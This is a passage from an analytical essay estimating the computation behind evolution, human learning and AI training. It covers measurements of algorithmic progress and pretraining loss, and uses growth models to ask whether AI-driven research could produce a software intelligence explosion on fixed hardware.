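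5 × 10¹⁴ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ joules

or about a microjoule. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules in 30 years, some 10¹⁶ times as much. More realistic assumptions barely matter. Recording which neurons each synapse connects would make the file about eight times as large, and storing each bit reliably, at around 1 electronvolt, would take some 50 times the Landauer energy. The total would still be less than a thousandth of a joule.

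Physically, a good configuration therefore requires almost no energy. Even a person's brain uses only about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, or $530 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and much of that energy goes to staying alive. If good configurations are expensive, it is because finding them takes a great many operations.

### Evolution, a lifetime and a training run

Evolution's search can be measured by the computation our ancestors' brains performed. If half a million ancestors were alive at any time, each with a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, their brains performed about 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP over the five million years or so since *Australopithecus*. The population is only illustrative and the early brains were smaller, but a few orders of magnitude either way would not change the comparison much. Counting the earlier evolution of nervous systems would add a great deal more. The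 total is enormous because the search went on for so long, even though it used little power at any one time. Half a million brains need only 10 megawatts, a hundredth of what a one-gigawatt data centre draws.

The result had to fit into a genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so a person can inherit at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, through the DNA sequence. Storing an adult's synapses took 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than 80,000 times as many, so genes cannot specify each synapse. They have to encode how to grow a brain and how to learn, and much of the rest must come from experience.

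Evolution also gained very little information from each life. An animal may learn a great deal, but selection reflects little beyond how many descendants it leaves. In Yudkowsky's worked example, about 250 mutations could spread one after another in five million years. Each spreads from one individual to a whole population of half a million, which takes about 19 bits to specify, for a total of fewer than 5,000 bits, or about 600 bytes. Even if a thousand times as many mutations spread side by side, the result would fit in a megabyte.

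A lifetime of learning takes far less computing. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years, with a plausible range of 10²² to 10²⁶. He put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent, and that rate would raise the lifetime total above 10³⁰. He thinks these amounts would be enough, but points out that it is harder to show that a machine could not manage with less.

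Training an AI is a search of the same general kind, in which developers use computing and data to find software that nobody would know how to write by hand. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure covers all stages of training, though a commenter there adds that the strongest models may have used more.

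| Search | Computing | Result | How the result spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution since *Australopithecus* | About 10³⁵ FLOP | Changes to a 750-megabyte genome | To children |
| One person's first 30 years | About 10²⁴ FLOP (10²² to 10²⁶) | An adult's synapses | By teaching, slowly and in part |
| Training most 2026 Claude models | Below 10²⁶ FLOP | A file of parameters | By exact copying |

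The energy for a training run is affordable. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts would need about 19 million kilowatt-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP, or $1.9 million of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real runs don't use chips at full capacity and also need power for cooling, so the bill might be a few times higher, which is still small compared with the price of the chips.

### What a child inherits

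At 10²⁶ FLOP, a model would need about a hundred times as much computation as a person does by the age of 30. This comparison alone doesn't show that a far better algorithm exists, because the person's 10²⁴ FLOP covers only the use of a learning algorithm inherited from evolution. Some part of the 10³⁵ FLOP evolution used should also be counted. The genome's small size doesn't make that part small, since a short program can take a very long search to find, as logical depth shows.

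The reply is fair, but it does not show that engineers need as much search as evolution did. Evolution's total includes every hour that every ancestor spent looking for food. Engineers can also study the finished brain and compare ideas without waiting a generation for each result. AI models also build on human writing and decades of research on methods.

AI's record so far suggests that engineers need much less compute than evolution did to find a good configuration. Ten million chips, ten times Cannell's upper bound on the world's high-end stock in 2023, would perform about 10³⁰ FLOP in three years, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the evolutionary figure. Researchers have used about that much compute to build systems that prove new theorems. These systems still lack some human abilities, so the compute needed to match humans completely remains unknown.

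### Thirteen orders of magnitude

The price of search matters more if much better configurations exist. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, a factor of ten trillion. They published this as a rough note for the research organisation Forethought. By comparison, they expect about 2 orders of magnitude from chips of the present kind and about 6 from chips near the Landauer limit. Their reasoning about software runs as follows:

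| Step | Orders of magnitude gained | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP | Starting point | The true figure could be 100 times higher or lower |
| GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ FLOP, so AI could become 100,000 times more efficient by matching the brain | 5 | The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 equals the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
| Better data and algorithms could surpass the brain | 4 to 12 | People's guesses about the size of each gain |
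| Total | 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13 | The gains multiply |

The second step is out of date. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the gap to the brain is 2 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the total falls to between 6 and 14 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10. Developers have perhaps already made some of the gains that the estimate placed in the future. The gap also measures inefficiency only if the model is about as capable as a person, and it could be anywhere from 0 to 4 orders of magnitude because of the uncertainty about the brain.

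Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to expect gains beyond the brain. People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of what they take in is poor teaching material. The brain is also undertrained, in that it gets little experience for its size, and a smaller network with more experience might do as well with less computing. Evolution searched blindly, under limits imposed by food and birth that machines don't face. These reasons make it plausible that the brain is not the best possible learner, but they don't establish how large each gain would be. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had asked people about possible improvements and had them guess the size of each. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than his model allowed, including in the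 direction of larger gains.

If the estimate is right, the equivalent of GPT-6 could be trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, thirteen orders of magnitude below 10²⁹. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do that in ten seconds. At the top of the range, training would take a thousandth of a second. If the model learned from as many words as a person meets in a lifetime, about 10 billion tokens by Cannell's estimate, that would allow only 100 operations per token, which is hard to believe. The estimate is less absurd if the gains exist only at large scale, as they might. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could then achieve what would otherwise take 10³⁹, even though tiny runs would not be useful, but developers would need large machines to benefit.

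Room for improvement also does not show what it takes to find the improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and estimates the computing used to develop them. Half would still have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight H100 chips, which is encouraging for an AI with limited hardware. The other half needed more, and it may include some of the most valuable ones, since Gundlach's group found that the largest gains came from methods that work best at scale. The catalogue also covers only successes, so it gives little indication of how many other ideas researchers tried and dropped.

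### One search, many copies

The best answer to the objection is that a developer has to do the search only once, however hard it is. This favours software over both brains and hardware. Bennett remarks that one bacterium seems far more complex than none, but a bottle full of its descendants is only slightly more complex than one. Once evolution had spent an immense time producing the first bacterium, the rest needed only a little nutrient.

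If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is divided among a million copies of the model, each copy's share is 10²⁰ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what a person's brain performs by the age of 30. People cannot share the computation this way, because each of them needs another 10²⁴ FLOP to learn.

Engineers can copy a better chip design too, but they have to manufacture each chip, whereas a better algorithm runs on existing ones. For a developer with a million H100s, doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as another million chips, or $30 billion at the 2023 price of about $30,000 each. A search for such an algorithm could use a tenth of the developer's chips for a year and still be worthwhile.

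This advantage has two limits. Cannell points out that a new learning algorithm usually requires another training run. Copying also spreads a discovery without making the next one. By the slow growth law, a million identical models have hardly more logical depth than one, so they still have to search for the next discovery, though they can search in parallel.

### Intelligence per joule

Some recent papers try to connect intelligence and energy directly, which might put a physical price on a good configuration. So far they define more than they prove. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, scores a system's intelligence, *I*, by its performance on a weighted list of tasks and divides its power use by that score. He then assumes that *I* can be at most α × *N*, where *N* is the number of irreversible operations and α is the most intelligence each operation can yield. Since each operation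 releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, it follows that

watts per unit of intelligence ≥ *F* × *kT* ln 2 / (α × *τ*)

where *F* is the hardware's overhead and *τ* is the running time. The algebra is correct, but the link between intelligence and irreversible operations goes in as an assumption, as Perrier acknowledges. Nothing in the theory fixes α, either. The better of the two sorting procedures described earlier has an α roughly 25,000 times higher, so its minimum power is lower by the same factor. The formula leaves the room for better algorithms entirely open.

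Another of his theorems, closer to the question here, is meant to limit how much intelligence a system can gain per joule by reorganising itself. The proof assumes that the gain is at most proportional to the number of bits the change requires. Software often breaks that rule, since correcting one character can make a useless program work. The units in the inequality as written also don't match, because it compares a quantity per joule with the sum of a quantity per second and a pure number.

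The bits-per-joule proposal has a firmer basis in physics. Under standard assumptions, its limit on learning follows from the fact that a system with finite memory has to erase something old to learn something new. It also measures how much a system's actions can influence its surroundings per joule. Treating learning and control as the two sides of intelligence is a choice of definition, and bits per joule is not meant as a general intelligence score.

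In *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, Chattopadhyay (2026) draws something like the contrast between noise and useful complexity. He defines intelligence as the power to make rare but valid outcomes more likely, so random novelty scores zero. If a rare kind of valid outcome would happen by itself with probability *δ*, and a system raises that probability to *p*, the system's score is (*p* − *δ*)/*δ*. For example, raising a one-in-a-thousand chance to one in two gives a score of 499.

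His main theorem says that a system can score highly only if its internal model recognises the outcomes worth aiming for. If the system can multiply the probability of a recognised outcome by at most 1,000, and its model recognises a tenth of the valid outcomes, measured by probability, its score cannot exceed 99.9. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the system never makes an unrecognised valid outcome more likely. Natural selection seems to violate this assumption, since it produced brains without modelling any future. A companion theorem shows that good recognition is nearly sufficient for a high score if the system can also act on it effectively.

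The scores depend on which baseline the user chooses and what the user counts as valid. Chattopadhyay gives expert human writers 5 × 10¹⁴, assuming that they almost always produce a sentence of the highest quality, and GPT-5 about an eighth of that. The factor of eight comes from an estimate that GPT-5's prose carries 0.03 fewer bits per letter than old books do, or 3 bits over 100 letters. That difference measures predictability, not insight. Despite its name, the score contains no joules, and his highest figures leave out the energy for measurement, memory and control. A high score therefore doesn't show how much effort it took to find the system.

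## How much of AI's progress has come from better algorithms

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress without agreeing on what intelligence is. They choose a result, such as a test score, and calculate how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an innovation that halves the compute needed as having a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2, meaning it doubles algorithmic efficiency.

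Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company's curve of performance against compute for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the new methods are 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3 times as efficient. The company's effective compute has risen tenfold, with a factor of 3 from extra compute and about 3.3 from better methods.

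Outsiders usually have to estimate algorithmic progress from published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* did so with 230 models and is the source of the estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times a year. It is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute this way, because later models usually had both. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

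### A sixfold gain a year

A more recent estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), covers models up to GPT-5. Most benchmarks (standard tests for AI) soon become too easy to compare models over several years, so the paper combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the scale can compare two models that never took the same test. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

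They then assumed that

capability = *c* × ln(training compute) + *q*

where *c* is how much extra compute helps and *q* is the quality of the methods. To find *c*, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a method. They had enough data for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the average *c* was 0.168. Among leading models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to achieve that, its logarithm would have to rise by 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6. So each year, developers needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before for the same capability.

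The answer depends heavily on which family supplies *c*:

| Family used to find *c* | *c* | Yearly rise in *q* | Yearly efficiency gain (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

A low *c* means compute helps little, so more of the progress must have come from better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for such an important number.

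On the same scale, the capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year in total. A rise of 0.3 with compute held fixed is a little over half of that. But the fixed-compute figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so better methods could account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of the progress, which is too wide a range to tell whether methods or compute contributed more.

### What Anthropic says about its own models

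Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see figures that outsiders have to guess, and he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, says people often overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. He puts a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP on most of the models released in 2026, only about five times the compute used to train GPT-4 in 2022. At a sixfold gain a year, methods would have become about 200 times more efficient in the three years after GPT-4's release. Claude models and GPT-4 are not strictly comparable, but a fivefold increase in compute looks far too small to explain the difference in what they can do.

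Overestimates of compute also distort public figures for algorithmic progress. If outsiders believe a model took 10²⁷ FLOP when it took 10²⁶, they credit hardware with a tenfold gain that came from better methods. Estimates such as the sixfold one could then be too low, but only if outsiders overestimate compute by a larger factor for recent models than for older ones, because a constant factor would leave the growth rate unchanged.

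This is the best evidence so far for the configuration view, since it concerns the strongest systems. But Kaplan means algorithms in a broad sense, which usually includes everything that improves a model without adding training compute.

### What else the measure can pick up

Gains from better training data can be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. To separate the two, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they took an openly published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of designs and text collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made pretraining 12 times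 more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model. These filters are algorithms too, but they improve models by selecting better human writing to learn from. That supports the shared-knowledge view at least as much as the view that the learning procedure matters most.

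Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Large training runs tend to fail in ways that small ones don't, and much of the work on design has gone into preventing this. Measuring efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP misses that contribution. Filtering may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good.

The two gains multiply to about 44 in six years. That is less than a factor of two a year, far below a factor of six. The experiment left out companies' secret methods and everything that happens after pretraining. It also used small models, which is important.

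Longer reasoning at run time also confuses estimates of algorithmic progress. A reasoning model does better partly because it uses more compute for each answer, but the usual calculation counts only training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg of Epoch AI that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer takes much more compute to produce. If a new model writes ten times as much for each answer, a developer with a fixed number of chips can produce only about a tenth as many answers.

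Developers can also train models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, uses unusual programming problems and allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their training at such conditions. It also says it might have missed a change, because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If much of the recent gain is limited to tasks with checkable answers, a single figure for efficiency overstates how much the methods have improved at everything else.

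A distilled model learns from the output of a larger model, so its own training compute leaves out most of the compute used to produce it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

Counting FLOP can also miss real improvements. FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the main calculations in a language model, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

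### The loss records

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining alone. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. Reinforcement learning can't lower this loss because it comes after pretraining, and longer reasoning can't because the measurement doesn't involve it.

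Companies had mostly kept these figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that all developers should share this measure, so that they can base common safety standards on it. (Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, and the loss is its logarithm.)

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 to that model means that it gives the right token a probability about 16 per cent higher on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the probability of the whole passage is higher by a factor of e¹⁵, or about three million.

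METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for a trend in OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in compute would normally make the loss fall more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before.

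Better algorithms, larger training runs or both could have made the loss fall seven times as fast, so algorithms are not necessarily improving seven times as fast. To work out their contribution, we would also need to know how much compute was used to train each model.

In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the forum user gw thinks a mixture of better methods and more computing power is the leading explanation for the recent rapid progress. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed its problems, it could apply all the methods it had saved up and use computing power it had not been able to exploit. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the rapid progress is partly a company catching up, and the pace might not last. gw does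 not claim to know that this happened.

The measurements are also open to doubt. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can change even if the model is no better or worse. OpenAI also admits that its sample of unseen text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Because the sample is code, a company could also lower the loss by training on more code.

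Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became much more capable over those nearly three years. thezvi infers that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a comparison in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This supports the configuration view, because two models that were about equally good at predicting text differed widely in capability. It is weaker evidence that hardware was unimportant, since reinforcement learning and longer answers both use compute.

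The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss began to fall much faster but two broader indexes of capability stayed on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis is that models may differ in how well they use longer output, so a better base model need not bring an equal gain on every test.

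Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which was also still falling. According to 机器之心, the last three points on the curve are for models that Anthropic had not released. The last, from November 2026, had a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The most serious challenge to the algorithmic explanation of AI's progress comes from experiments that test past innovations one by one. Gundlach and colleagues replaced parts of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older kind of network, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because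 some of their effects overlapped.

That older network was an LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a running summary from one token to the next. Since 2017 most language models have been transformers, which can look back directly at any earlier token. The team trained both kinds at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute developers typically used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

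They also examined advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. A 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues put too little into data. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a rule named after their model Chinchilla. The two recipes work about equally well for small models, but the difference grows with compute.

For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gains over an LSTM come to:

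| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that help about equally at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over ten years is about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain the team attributes to better hardware over the same period under Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips doubling in power about every two years. A large developer would conclude from these figures that algorithms had improved much faster than chips, while a small one could conclude that chips had improved faster.

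These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters. By the usual rules of thumb, training one takes around 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the amount in the table. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the figure of 352 a great deal. But when the team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years learning to scale them as they have spent on transformers. The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data or many small innovations that nobody tested might explain the gap.

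Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their estimate. Their equation assumes that methods improve equally fast at 10²¹ FLOP and at 10²⁵ FLOP. They think methods could improve faster for larger runs, but they did not have enough data to test this.

### Exponential progress without a new algorithm

If an innovation works better at larger scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that saves compute by using only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model every year, each time with more compute. It is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so progress against that baseline is zero. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year, even though nobody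 has invented anything new, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute.

Davidson's imaginary company can check for this effect by training again with its 2026 methods, using only the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, the gain with hardware held fixed is a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.3 when the company let its compute grow. The lower figure is the one that matters for an AI that cannot get more chips. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the difference small. Over a decade, as in the comparison with LSTMs, the difference can be very large.

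The transformer was still important. By the same calculation, a developer in 2023 who had kept the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute. But much of that benefit depended on larger machines, so some of the credit can go to scale, and there is no unique way to divide it.

Hardware also affects which algorithms people find. An idea that gives a 10 per cent improvement at small scale and a factor of four at large scale looks hardly worth pursuing to someone with a few chips. Some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers who ran only small experiments would discard them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as reduce their benefits. Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.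 The compute used to find out how to train a Claude model is separate from the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train it.

### What the companies have not published

Gundlach's group covered innovations only up to 2023, and nobody has published a similar breakdown for the methods used in 2026 models. McCandlish's figure of 10²⁶ is an upper limit on the compute used for most of the Claude models released in 2026, so it doesn't show how much each one took or how the amount changed from year to year. Davidson has asked companies to publish the results of training with new methods on the previous year's compute, which would show how much of the gain remains when hardware stays fixed.

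The companies have a commercial reason to keep such results to themselves. METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Even the researchers at both organisations who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

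## Whether better algorithms can feed on themselves without more hardware

Until companies publish such results, outsiders cannot tell how much of AI's progress would continue if the supply of hardware stopped growing. A simple model can still show how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion.

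Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the feedback with an imaginary AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does. It writes one paper a month, and all progress comes from papers. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies of the AI. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers. Two copies write those in a month and a half, so the second doubling is quicker than the first despite needing more work. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes a quarter less time, and all of them together take eight months.

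If every doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

### The growth model

In the general version, *S* is software efficiency and *R* is cumulative research, meaning all the work so far on improving the software. If both start at 1, then

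*S* = *R*^*r*

where *r*, the returns to research, is the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of research. Doubling *S* means multiplying *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Once AIs do all the research on fixed hardware, the rate of research is proportional to *S*, because twice the efficiency allows twice as many copies. Each doubling therefore needs more research than the last, but the AIs do it at twice the rate:

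time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

If the first doubling takes a month, the model gives these results:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 110 times higher |
| 1 | The same | About 4,100 times higher |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | Infinite after about nine months |

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the last row only means that *r* must fall at some point. The rough estimate of how far software could improve, with its midpoint adjusted to ten orders of magnitude, allows about 33 doublings. In the model, all of them would take about nine months at *r* = 1.2.

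The first row shows that progress can slow down and still be fast. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that the capacity of leading AI systems has recently grown 64-fold a year, including the growth in hardware. A "fizzle" with *r* = 0.8 could therefore bring another year of progress at about the present pace, starting from an AI that can already do research.

The initial doubling time of one month is a guess, chosen mainly for illustration. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they expect a huge automated workforce to shorten that time. The chips that trained a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But if the first AI researchers need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

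If improvement is measured in doublings, *r* corresponds to Yudkowsky's *k*, the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. One doubling of efficiency doubles the rate of research, and a doubling of research brings *r* more doublings of efficiency. The threshold is 1 in both cases, but below it Yudkowsky's chain of improvements dies out, while the AIs in the growth model keep working and keep improving at a slowing pace. At *r* = 0.8, every doubling of the elapsed time eventually brings 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 doublings of efficiency, compared with 0.8 without the feedback.

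### When experiments need chips

The model so far treats research as pure thought. In practice, researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. Twice as many AI researchers sharing the same chips may not get twice as much research done. Suppose the rate of research grows only as *S*^*a*, where *a* is less than 1. Then

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2^*a* = 2^((1 − *ar*)/*r*)

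and progress speeds up only if *ar* is above 1. With *r* at 1.2 and *a* at 0.5, each doubling takes about 26 per cent longer than the last, instead of 11 per cent less. With *a* at 0.5, an explosion needs *r* to be above 2.

The size of *a* depends largely on which experiments matter. If a better method can train a model as good as GPT-3 with half the compute, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Both the thinking and the testing then grow with *S*, and *a* could be close to 1. But if researchers learn only from experiments that each use, say, a hundredth of their chips, they can never run more than a hundred at a time, however good their software becomes. Eth and Davidson accept that by the time the best model is a "GPT-12", experiments on models like GPT-3 may not be informative.

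They hope that AIs could learn more from small experiments, and point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was predicting how a known method would scale. Choosing among new methods is harder if some of the best look unimpressive at small scale, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale, suggests that some do.

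Coordination could also keep *a* below 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways to divide their work and combine the results. Historically, ways of organising research have developed fast enough that researchers were usually scarcer. That could change if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold in a few months. A million AIs might then spend much of their time repeating one another's work.

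### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
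| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard kind | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider the image-recognition figure the most relevant, and it could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field. The reinforcement-learning figure is about learning from less data, which may or may not save computing. The last figure is the roughest. The typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year.

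Eth and Davidson think *r* might be up to twice as high once they include improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. They allow perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which gives them a best guess of 1 to 4 for large language models. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while hardware was growing. This reduction has the same effect as setting *a* at 0.5 in the model above, so the reduced range should be compared directly with 1, without a second deduction for scarce chips.

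The threshold is in the middle of that range. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30 to 60 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion once AI can do all AI research, if hardware stays fixed and society does not intervene. They chose the adjustments by judgement, and each is as large as a factor of two, so the data are weak evidence of which side of the threshold AI is on.

The value of *r* also depends heavily on what counts as research effort. One estimate is that training methods become six times as efficient each year, which is 2.6 doublings. On that estimate, *r* is 2.6 if research effort doubles every year, 1.3 if it quadruples, and 1 if it grows sixfold. An analyst who counts only researchers may get 2.6, while one who also counts the chips they use for experiments may get 1.3 or 1.

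*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models of this kind. The resulting estimates could be too high or too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says some earlier analyses relied on overly conservative estimates, but also suggests that most software progress may come from better data. An automated workforce could filter data more carefully, but filtering does not add to the supply of human writing, and generating new training data with a model uses the same scarce chips.

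### Whether thinking can replace chips

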